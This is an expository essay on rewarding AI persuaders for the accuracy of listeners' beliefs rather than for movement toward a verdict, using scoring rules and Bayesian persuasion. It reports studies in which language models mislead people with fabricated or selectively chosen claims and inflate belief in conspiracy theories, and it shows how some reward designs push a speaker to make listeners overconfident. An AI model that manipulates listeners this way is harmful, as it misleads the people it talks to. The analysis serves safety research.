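# Persuading people toward calibrated credence rather than toward a fixed verdict

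## Persuading toward a verdict and persuading toward an accurate credence

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes or does by communicating with them. Persuaders usually have a conclusion in mind, as when a barrister argues for acquittal or a campaigner asks for a vote, and by that standard they succeed when the audience ends up closer to it. Persuasion can also be judged by whether the audience's beliefs become more accurate, whichever way they have to move. The choice between these standards now matters in practice because developers can train a language model (a program that learns from large bodies of text and can hold a conversation) to persuade people, and training requires a definition of success.

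A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone who is sure the claim is true has a credence of 1, and someone who thinks it is equally likely to be true or false has a credence of 0.5. The speaker, here usually a language model, tries to change the credence of the listener, who is a person or, in some experiments, a second model standing in for one.

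Suppose a city has closed a bridge for repairs. The available evidence, such as the contractor's progress and the record of similar repairs, supports a 70% probability that the bridge will reopen by June. One listener has heard only the mayor's announcement and puts the probability at 90%. Another remembers earlier overruns and puts it at 20%.

Suppose a developer rewards the speaker more the closer listeners come to "yes, it reopens by June". Under this verdict objective, someone fixes the conclusion in advance, and the speaker has reason to raise both listeners' credences. Under the accuracy objective, the reward depends on how accurate the listener's later credence is, so the speaker has reason to lower the first listener's credence and raise the second's until both are near 70%.

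Raising the doubtful listener's credence from 20% serves both objectives until it reaches 70%, the level the evidence supports. If a speaker arguing for the verdict brings both listeners to 95%, the doubtful listener ends up 25 points from 70% instead of 50, but the confident listener, who started at 90%, ends up 25 points away instead of 20. The average movement toward "yes" is 40 points. A speaker who brings both listeners to exactly 70% produces an average movement of only 15 points, because the confident listener moves down. Measuring only movement toward "yes" would therefore rank the second speaker as much less persuasive, even though that speaker left both listeners with an accurate credence.

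The accuracy objective differs from a verdict objective with "70%" as the verdict because its target changes with the evidence. If the contractor goes bankrupt in April and the supported probability drops to 10%, a speaker with the accuracy objective now has reason to lower both listeners' credences, while a speaker with the verdict objective still has reason to push them toward "yes".

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) contains a reward of the verdict kind, written out as a formula. The researchers trained a small model as the persuader and used a larger one, whose settings stayed frozen, as the listener. After each turn they probed the listener model's belief on a scale that runs from −1 to +1, and they paid the persuader

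$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

where $B_t$ is the average over the probes after turn $t$. They paid for the change because paying for the level would reward the persuader for a receptiveness it had not created. Over a whole conversation the payments add up to $(B_T - B_0)/2$, so only the first and last beliefs count. Since this term favours ending on a higher belief, the researchers added a separate reward at the end of the conversation to keep it in check. Carried over to the bridge, with 0% as −1 and 100% as +1, moving the doubtful listener from 20% to 95% earns 0.75, and stopping at 70% earns 0.50. Correcting the confident listener from 90% to 70% costs the speaker 0.20. No term in the formula depends on whether the belief is true.

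### How persuasion studies keep score

Experiments on people mostly measure persuasion the same way. Participants rate a statement from 0 to 100, read a message or hold a conversation, and rate the statement again. The researchers report how many points participants moved toward the speaker's assigned side, often compared with a control group. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, for example, success meant a shift of about 2 to 4 points in support for a policy.

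*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much larger experiment of this type. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers gave each model a stance to argue for and one of eight persuasion strategies. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average agreement afterwards between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

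The models' instructions and how their developers had trained them mattered more than their size or their knowledge of the individual listener. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least a dozen candidate replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most, so it was optimizing for persuasion toward a verdict. On openly available models, this method added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3.

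The researchers then checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower that share. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Using the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points. In the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

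Falsehoods do not appear to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion, and once the researchers held that number constant, they found no sign that inaccurate claims helped. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of packing a conversation with claims. Even so, a developer who optimises a model to change people's views gets one that makes more inaccurate claims.

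These numbers also do not show whether any participant ended up with a more accurate belief. The fact-checking covered the models' claims, while the 0 to 100 scale recorded agreement with political stances. Agreement that a tax should rise is not a credence, because no later event settles whether the person was right. The accuracy objective applies only to claims that can turn out true or false, such as a claim about how much the tax would raise.

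The stakes of the choice have since grown. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, although the effects on opinion shrank greatly over the following months. Relative to a control group, the models also raised more than three times as much in real donations to a charity as professional canvassers did.

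The same experiments suggest that the models' advantage came from how much they wrote. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human typing speeds and message lengths, that number fell to about 12, and their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims persuaded better than false ones, persuading people toward a fixed verdict would do limited harm, since speakers on the wrong side would tend to lose. Researchers disagree about how far true claims have this advantage.

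*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated the belief again. This scale is much closer to a credence than agreement with a policy is. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of false claims the models made when they argued for the theory.

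| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

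Except when the prompt demanded accuracy, the models were about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. Such corrections generally left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. With the unsafeguarded model, 16% of participants moved 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Yet participants rated the model as better informed and more collaborative when it misled them, and their trust in AI rose more.

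The accuracy prompt cut the pro-conspiracy effect by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking effect about the same. Part of the cut came from conversations in which the model began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it had been told to defend. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released with its own safeguards, behaved this way without any such prompt, and the people it was supposed to convince ended up 14 points less convinced. So developers can build a model that favours the truth, but judging by the other three recent models, they do not do so by default.

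Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, report a more encouraging result from four experiments with 4,607 participants. Messages meant to be truthful persuaded readers more than messages meant to be false. According to Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, people in two of the experiments wrote short messages based on what they believed to be true, based on what they believed to be false, or with no constraint. In the other two, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the messages under the same conditions. Separate participants then judged the messages. Those meant to be false often lowered belief in the claim they argued for, and people with no constraint mostly kept to the truth.

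By contrast, in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had 100 students each record one video about a real news story and one about an invented story. Viewers, who earned money for telling them apart, believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. The students had expected 67% and 51%, so they greatly overestimated how much telling the truth would help them.

These results are probably compatible. Fay and colleagues found that how true a message seemed mattered most for persuasion, and a false message can seem true when the reader has nothing to check it against. Viewers of a 30-second video about an unfamiliar event are in that position, as are people already unsure about a conspiracy theory who hear a dozen specific claims about it from a fluent model. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false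 had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also differ in format, topic and speaker. Still, the conversations with current models most closely resemble what a deployed persuader would do, and they give little reason to rely on listeners to filter out falsehoods.

### Why reward the listener's accuracy

Requiring the speaker to say only true things seems to help, but not enough. Even under the accuracy prompt, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. In the conversations where it argued for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, for instance by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) observed the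 same thing in news writing in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*. They used language models to write articles that varied in slant and truthfulness, and found that outright fabrications moved opinion no more than a one-sided selection of facts from mainstream reporting.

In the bridge example, a speaker could truthfully tell the confident listener that the new deck is finished and the crew works weekends, but leave out that the safety inspection has no date. Each sentence would pass a fact-check, but the listener's credence would rise from 90% to 95%. A reward based on the listener's credence would reflect this harm.

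Choosing the right verdict doesn't solve the problem either. In the conspiracy study, the debunking model made people more accurate because the side it argued happened to be true in about nine cases out of ten. For the few theories that the fact-check rated true, the same instruction had the model argue for the wrong side. And when the evidence supports a credence of 70%, neither "yes" nor "no" is the right target.

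The case for building AI to make listeners' beliefs more accurate came partly from people worried about AI's effect on public reasoning. In January 2024, Finnveden argued in *Project ideas* that people still had a chance to steer AI toward helping them find the truth and away from persuading them of falsehoods. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* proposes experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when claims are hard to verify.

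*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) turned the idea into a training objective. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the model's texts enable that reader to make calibrated forecasts on related questions. A forecaster is calibrated when about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out true, and likewise at every other level. Because the reader's forecasts are numbers, the researchers could grade them with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best, in expectation, by stating the true probability.

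The bridge example assumed that somebody knew the evidence supported 70%. In March nobody knows the answer, and the speaker may be no better informed than the listener. One question is what a speaker under the accuracy objective would do in that situation. The other is whether developers can train a model on this objective, and measure its effect on people's beliefs, at the scale on which researchers already measure movement toward a verdict.

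## How a listener's belief is scored

In June the bridge will either reopen or stay closed. Researchers can then compare a credence with the outcome, although neither outcome would prove that 70% was the right credence to hold in March. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a credence and an outcome into a number. The choice of formula matters a great deal for the accuracy objective, because a speaker trained on that number will learn to produce whichever beliefs score best.

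### The Brier score, the log score and propriety

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one of the most popular scoring rules, originally for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between credence and outcome, $(q-x)^2$, where $q$ is the listener's credence that the bridge will reopen by June and $x$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A listener at 70% scores 0.09 if the bridge reopens by June and 0.49 if it does not.

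In March the speaker cannot know which of these it will be, but can work out the average. Write $p$ for the probability that the evidence supports, as far as the speaker can tell. With probability $p$ the score will be $(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it will be $q^2$. The expected score is therefore

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

where the last step adds and subtracts $p^2$. The term $p(1-p)$ is the same whatever the listener believes. It measures how unpredictable the claim is on the speaker's evidence, and for the bridge it equals 0.21. The other term, $(q-p)^2$, is the only part that the speaker can affect, and it vanishes only when the listener's credence equals $p$.

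The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the listener gave to what happened, so it is $\ln q$ if the bridge reopens and $\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the score to a 1952 paper by Good. The table gives the expected value of both scores for the bridge when $p = 0.7$.

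| Listener's credence | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity |
| 20% | 0.46 | −1.19 |

Both scores are best at 70%, and statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better than by stating the probability they really hold, and strictly proper if they would expect any other statement to do worse. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, split the expected score of any proper rule as above, into a part that depends only on the true probability and a non-negative penalty for departing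 from it. With the log score, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Propriety is a result about forecasters who are scored on the probability they state themselves. Under the accuracy objective, the speaker is scored on the listener's credence instead. The same mathematics implies that the speaker would like the listener to end up at the speaker's own credence, but not that the speaker will state that number or say only true things along the way.

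A single outcome can also favor the listener with the worse credence. If the bridge stays closed, which the speaker gives a 30% chance, the listener who stayed at 20% scores 0.04 and the listener who moved to 70% scores a worse 0.49. Better credences score better only on average, so a test needs many questions.

### Paying for movement toward the truth

A developer who has the outcomes might see no need for the squares. Persuasion researchers already measure how many points a listener moves, so the developer could wait until June, check whether the bridge is open, and pay the speaker for every point the listener moved toward the right answer. Unlike a verdict objective, this payment depends on the truth, since a speaker who talked people into "yes" loses money if the bridge stays closed.

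Let $q_0$ be the listener's credence before the conversation. The payment is $q - q_0$ if the bridge reopens and $q_0 - q$ if it does not, so its expected value is

$$p(q - q_0) + (1-p)(q_0 - q) = (2p-1)(q - q_0)$$

At $p = 0.7$ this is 0.4 times the movement toward "yes". It increases linearly with $q$ and is largest at $q = 1$, so a speaker who is only 70% sure has a financial reason to make the listener certain. The same holds for any $p$ above one half. For any $p$ below one half, the speaker does best by moving the listener to $q = 0$.

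The two listeners from the bridge example show how far this departs from accuracy. The speaker earns an expected 0.20 for moving the doubtful listener from 20% to 70%, and 0.32 for moving them all the way to 100%. The confident listener starts at 90%, and the speaker would lose 0.08 by correcting them to 70% but gain 0.04 by pushing them to 100%. Under the Brier score, the correction improves that listener's expected score by 0.04 and the push worsens it by 0.05.

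The factor $q - q_0$ is the speaker's reward under a plain verdict objective with "yes" as the verdict. In expectation, then, rewarding movement toward the truth is the same as treating the more likely answer as the verdict and scaling the reward by $|2p-1|$. When the evidence is evenly balanced, this scale is zero, so the speaker gains nothing by bringing a listener down from 99% to 50%, although doing so would cut the expected Brier score from 0.49 to 0.25.

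The same problem arises in forecasting with the linear score, which gives forecasters the probability they assigned to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery call this score intuitively appealing but show that it is improper. In their example, a forecaster whose belief is a bell-shaped curve can expect a higher score by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around the peak. Payment for movement is the change in the linear score over the conversation, so it has the same fault.

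The two rewards agree when the speaker knows the answer. If $p$ is 1, both are highest at a credence of 1, and if $p$ is 0, both are highest at 0. They nearly agree when the speaker is nearly sure, because overshooting to certainty adds $(1-p)^2$ to the expected Brier score. That is 0.0025 at $p = 0.95$, but 0.09 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.16 at $p = 0.6$. A developer would therefore lose little by rewarding movement when the task is to debunk plainly false claims.

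Movement is an unsafe reward even when the developer has an answer key, because the $p$ in the formula is the speaker's probability. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of quiz questions with settled answers, and the model is 70% sure of its answer to many of them. On each of those, the model gets more reward on average by making the listener certain. It would learn to speak with full confidence whenever it had a best guess, and would presumably do the same on questions that nobody has settled.

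### Calibration is only part of accuracy

For a single claim the listener's error is the distance between $q$ and $p$, but outside worked examples nobody observes $p$. Over many claims researchers can get at it indirectly, by gathering all the claims to which a listener gave the same credence and counting how many turned out true. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy used this grouping to split the average Brier score into three terms. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives them step by step. Let $b$ be the share of all the claims that came true, and let $s$ be the share that came true among the claims to which the listener gave the same credence $q$. Then, averaging over all the claims,

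$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\text{average of }(s-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{average of }(q-s)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on how often the claims come true. If 60% of them do, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Calibration error, which meteorologists confusingly call reliability, is the average squared gap between each credence and the share of claims at that credence that come true. Resolution measures how much that share varies from one credence to another, and higher resolution lowers the score.

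Suppose four people give their credence that each of 200 bridge repairs will finish on time. In 100 of the repairs the contractor is on schedule, and 90 of these finish on time. The other 100 are in trouble, and 30 of these finish on time. The table gives each person's credences.

| Listener | Repairs on schedule | Repairs in trouble | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
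| Knows only the overall rate | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Knows which are in trouble | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Knows, but is overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Has it backwards | 10% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The first listener is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the repairs they rated at 60% did finish on time, but they cannot tell which repairs are in trouble. Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasts that repeat the historical average are calibrated by construction. The overconfident listener is badly calibrated but still scores better, because knowing which repairs are in trouble improves the score more than overconfidence worsens it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states the general condition that a forecast beats the average rate when its resolution is larger than its calibration error.

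A speaker rewarded only for the listener's calibration could earn that reward by talking the listener out of what they know. The speaker could tell the overconfident listener that six repairs in ten finish on time and that nobody should read much into the details of any one project. If the listener accepts this, their calibration becomes perfect, but their Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.24. The speaker would not need to know anything about any particular bridge.

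Calibration error is also easier to fix than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert point out in a guide to forecast verification that a statistician can in principle correct a forecaster's calibration afterwards, but that no such correction can improve resolution. If the overconfident listener's "100%" predictions come true 90% of the time and their "0%" predictions 30% of the time, relabelling those credences as 90% and 30% would recover the second listener's score exactly. Relabelling can't help the first listener, who gave every repair the same number.

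Resolution alone would be a poor goal too. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that it ignores direction, so a forecaster who is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution. The fourth listener in the table has as much resolution as the second and by far the worst score. A strictly proper score avoids both problems because it includes both calibration and resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's split to proper scores in general, including the log score. So although *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* defines its aim as calibration, its training reward, the log score of the reader's forecast, also measures resolution.

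Researchers have started to apply the split between calibration and resolution to language models as forecasters. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared five ways of organising agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They wanted to see whether arrangements with similar total scores differed in how much of their error came from calibration and how much from resolution. Three of their five advance predictions held, but with only 100 questions, no difference between two arrangements survived correction for multiple comparisons. They also quote Brier scores from a 2024 forecasting benchmark: 0.096 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 0.121 for the general public. That gap of 0.025 equals the loss from stating a probability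 16 points away from the supported one on every question.

### Accuracy gain

A listener's later score reflects what the speaker did and also what the listener already knew. To separate them, researchers can score the listener before the conversation as well and take the difference. The accuracy gain is the score after the conversation minus the score before it, with the sign reversed for the Brier score so that a positive gain is always an improvement:

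$$(q_0 - x)^2 - (q - x)^2$$

In expectation, the unpredictable part $p(1-p)$ cancels, leaving $(q_0-p)^2 - (q-p)^2$. With $p = 0.7$, moving the doubtful listener from 20% to 70% scores 0.25, and moving the confident one from 90% to 70% scores 0.04.

Subtracting the earlier score leaves the speaker's best message unchanged. The earlier score depends on $q_0$ and on what happens to the bridge, and the speaker controls neither, so the subtraction lowers the expected reward by the same amount for every possible message. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) gives the general result that two scoring rules that differ only by a function of the outcome impose the same penalty for departing from the true probability. The subtraction does change what a reward of zero means. A speaker who says nothing now earns exactly zero, one who leaves the listener with a worse score earns less than zero, and no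 speaker gets credit for what the listener already knew.

The argument holds only if the researchers record $q_0$ before the speaker says anything. If they recorded it after the speaker's opening message, the speaker could gain by first misleading the listener and then correcting the false impression.

Dividing the accuracy gain by the listener's earlier score, to get a percentage improvement, can reverse the speaker's incentive when it is done one claim at a time. Meteorologists call ratios of this type skill scores, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the speaker's reward is the confident listener's accuracy gain divided by that listener's earlier Brier score. If the bridge reopens, the earlier score is only 0.01, so the division multiplies any gain or loss by 100. If it stays closed, the earlier score is 0.81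 and the multiplier is about 1.2. The reward then depends mostly on the case where the listener was already nearly right, and the speaker does best by moving the listener to 99.5%. For the doubtful listener, the same calculation gives about 13%. Both listeners would end up further from 70% than they started. Murphy showed that this distortion fades when one divides a total over many independent forecasts, so a percentage can still be used to report results, though it is a bad training reward.

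Economists also arrived at the accuracy gain, through prediction markets, where people trade on future events and the price serves as a shared probability. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a version that works without matching buyers to sellers. The market displays a current estimate, which anyone may change. Once the outcome is known, a trader receives the score of the estimate they set and pays the score of the estimate they replaced. With the log score, the net payment is a constant times $\log(p'/p)$, where $p$ and $p'$ are the old and new probabilities of the outcome that occurred. If we treat the listener's credence as the displayed estimate, this payment is the accuracy gain.

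Hanson showed that a trader loses nothing by leaving the estimate alone and expects the largest profit from setting it to what they believe. Each trader pays out what the previous one received, so the payments in between cancel and only the first and last estimates affect the total.

The same cancellation makes it possible to reward a speaker turn by turn. If the doubtful listener goes from 20% to 50% after one message and from 50% to 70% after the next, the expected gains are 0.21 and 0.04, which add up to the 0.25 for a single jump from 20% to 70%. Misleading the listener early to correct them later would earn nothing overall, since the second step would only recover what the first lost. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* also uses turn-by-turn rewards, but they add up to the change in belief instead of the accuracy gain.

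The analogy is limited because a trader moves the estimate by typing in a new number, while a speaker has to find words that move a person, who may overreact or not listen. Hanson observed that people who exchange opinions in conversation converge less than the theory of rational agents predicts, which is partly why he looked to markets and scoring rules.

### Choosing between the Brier score and the log score

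Any strictly proper score gives the speaker the same ideal target, so the choice of score matters only for listeners who miss that target, as most will in practice. In the first table, for example, when the evidence supports 70%, listeners at 50% and 90% are equally far off under the Brier score, but the listener at 90% does worse under the log score. A speaker unsure how much a message will move listeners would therefore be more cautious under the log score.

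Inflating people's credence can lead them to make the wrong decision. Suppose commuters are deciding whether to cancel their ferry passes because a bridge may reopen. A commuter who would be stranded without the ferry cancels only if their credence that the bridge will reopen is perhaps above 90%, while someone who could easily drive round cancels above 30%. If the evidence supports 70% and a speaker pushes everyone to 95%, only commuters with thresholds between those two numbers change their decision, and they cancel when they should not.

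A developer could score listeners by a single threshold, for example by counting how many end up on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes such scores as proper but not strictly proper, because they depend only on which side of the threshold a credence falls on. If the probability in the bridge example is 70%, a listener at 51% and a listener at 99% would earn the same score, and the speaker would have no reason to prefer either.

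Averaging over all thresholds restores the distinction. Gneiting and Raftery present Schervish's 1989 result that essentially every proper score for yes-or-no claims is a weighted sum of these single-threshold scores. The Brier score gives every threshold from 0 to 1 the same weight. The log score gives threshold $\theta$ a weight of $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. Choosing the Brier score assumes that listeners' decision thresholds are spread evenly over the scale. The log score suits cases where many important decisions depend on whether something is very unlikely or merely unlikely, as with evacuations, insurance and the side effects of medicines.

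If a listener puts the chance of a structural failure at 0.1% when the evidence supports 1%, the Brier score penalizes the error as much as believing 50.9% when the evidence supports 50%, because both beliefs are off by 0.9 percentage points. The log score penalizes the first error almost 90 times as much as the second. A speaker rewarded according to the Brier score has almost no reason to spend a listener's time on small probabilities, even when the consequences are large.

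The drawback of this sensitivity is that a listener who gives a credence of zero to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which outweighs any number of good answers. The worst possible Brier score is 1. Some people will choose 0 or 100 on a slider without meaning that they would bet everything on their answer. The overconfident listener in the repairs example, who beat the base rate by the Brier score, would have the worst possible log score. Dawid and Musio describe a related weakness in statistical estimation. A small amount of bad data can typically shift an estimate based on the log score without limit, while under mild conditions its influence on an estimate based on the Brier score is bounded.

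*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out two attractions of the log score. A forecaster's log scores add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave, step by step, to everything that happened, and the score can be interpreted in bits of information. But the paper considers other properties of the log score undesirable in a practical system for training forecasters.

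The two scores also differ on questions with more than two answers. Suppose two listeners each give 50% to June. The first splits the rest equally between July and later, and the second puts it all on July. If the bridge reopens in June, their log scores are identical, because the log score depends only on the probability given to the actual month. The Brier score, summed over the three answers, is 0.375 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so it penalises the second more for putting the rest on a single wrong month.

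A speaker may also have to do research before having anything worth telling the listener, and the choice of score affects how strongly it rewards that effort. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) looked for the proper score that most encourages a forecaster to put effort into gathering information when the expected payment has an upper limit. They measured the incentive as the expected score after seeing the information minus the expected score before it, which is the accuracy gain of someone who updates correctly. They found the quadratic score, their name for the Brier score, optimal in a setting where each new piece of information shifts the forecast only slightly, and the log score optimal for a forecaster estimating a coin's bias from repeated flips. If the limit applies to every individual payment and not just to the average, the log score is ruled out because its losses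 have no floor.

A developer who wants to use the log score can avoid infinite penalties by letting listeners answer only between 1% and 99%, which caps the penalty at about 4.6. But then a listener can't report a probability of one in a thousand, and a speaker gains nothing by conveying the difference between that and one in a hundred.

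## What a speaker paid for accuracy would disclose to a rational listener

A proper score determines which credence the speaker wants the listener to end up with, but the speaker still has to decide what to say. Economists have studied this decision for a strictly rational listener, who updates her credences on new evidence using Bayes' rule and takes into account what the speaker wants. Few people reason like this, but she is a useful first case because the speaker's influence on her does not depend on her making mistakes.

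### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if her credence in guilt reaches 0.5. Both start with a credence of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena, and must by law report the result in full.

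Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate test. Among 100 defendants, this test incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. The judge's credence in the guilt of anyone it incriminates is 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

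The table scores the judge's beliefs, which Kamenica and Gentzkow had no need to do.

| Investigation | Judge's credence in guilt | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% for everyone | 0% | 70% | 0.21 |
| The prosecutor's best | 50% for 60 defendants, 0% for 40 | 60% | 70% | 0.15 |
| Fully revealing | 100% for 30 defendants, 0% for 70 | 30% | 100% | 0 |

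The prosecutor doesn't care about accuracy but still improves the judge's Brier score, because even a biased test carries some information. But the judge's verdicts are no better, since she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. A speaker paid for the accuracy of the judge's credence would choose the fully revealing test, which would halve the number of convictions.

### Why full disclosure scores best

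When a rational listener holds a credence of $q$, the claim is true in a share $q$ of such cases, so her expected Brier score is $q(1-q)$. The graph of this score is an arch that rises from 0 at $q=0$ to 0.25 at $q=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $q=1$. Evidence moves her to one of several possible credences that average to her present one. Because the curve is an arch, her expected score across those credences is lower, and so better, than her present one. The prosecutor's test moves a credence of 0.3 to 0 with probability 0.4 or to 0.5 with probability 0.6, which lowers the expected score from 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Further evidence splits the 0.5 again, and the score keeps improving until every credence is 0 or 1.

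If $q_0$ is her credence beforehand, the expected accuracy gain is

$$q_0(1-q_0) - \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] = \mathbb{E}[(q-q_0)^2]$$

The expected improvement in the listener's Brier score is the average squared distance that her credence moves. For the prosecutor's test it is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. In Murphy's terms it is all resolution, since a rational listener who shares the speaker's prior has no calibration error.

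The result does not depend on the Brier score. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) starts from the fact that under any proper score where higher is better, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of their belief, meaning it curves upward like a bowl. More information therefore never lowers the expected score. The paper also shows that any decision problem is equivalent to some proper score, because a rule can take a person's stated belief, find the best action for that belief, and award whatever that action earns. The judge's choice of verdict is such a problem, but its score is not strictly proper, which is how the prosecutor's test could leave the judge's expected score unchanged.

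Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker does best to disclose everything if their payoff is convex in the listener's belief, and nothing if it is concave (curving downward). The prosecutor's payoff is neither, since it jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 0.5, and the best investigation reveals some of the information but not all of it. A speaker rewarded for accuracy has a convex payoff and so discloses everything.

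A speaker paid for accuracy would disclose everything they know or could find out. Sharing all the evidence about the bridge brings a rational listener to 70% credence. The expected Brier score is still 0.21 because nobody can yet predict the outcome any better.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also analyse a case between accuracy and a fixed verdict. A lobbyist funds a study to influence a politician, who will set a policy at the level she expects to be best for society. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best one and one that the interest group favours regardless, and the lobbyist's loss is the squared distance between the chosen policy and this ideal. The lobbyist does best to fund a fully revealing study if the weight on the socially best policy is above one half, and no study if it is below, however extreme the group's favoured policy is. The same algebra applies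 to a speaker penalized for the squared distance between a listener's credence and a blend of the truth and a set verdict. With 60% weight on the truth, this speaker would still disclose everything to a rational listener.

### Why a rational listener cannot expect to be moved

The judge's possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, average to her present one: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This holds for any investigation, because if she expected the evidence to raise her credence on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit rationality puts on a speaker. For any distribution of later credences with that average, some investigation produces it.

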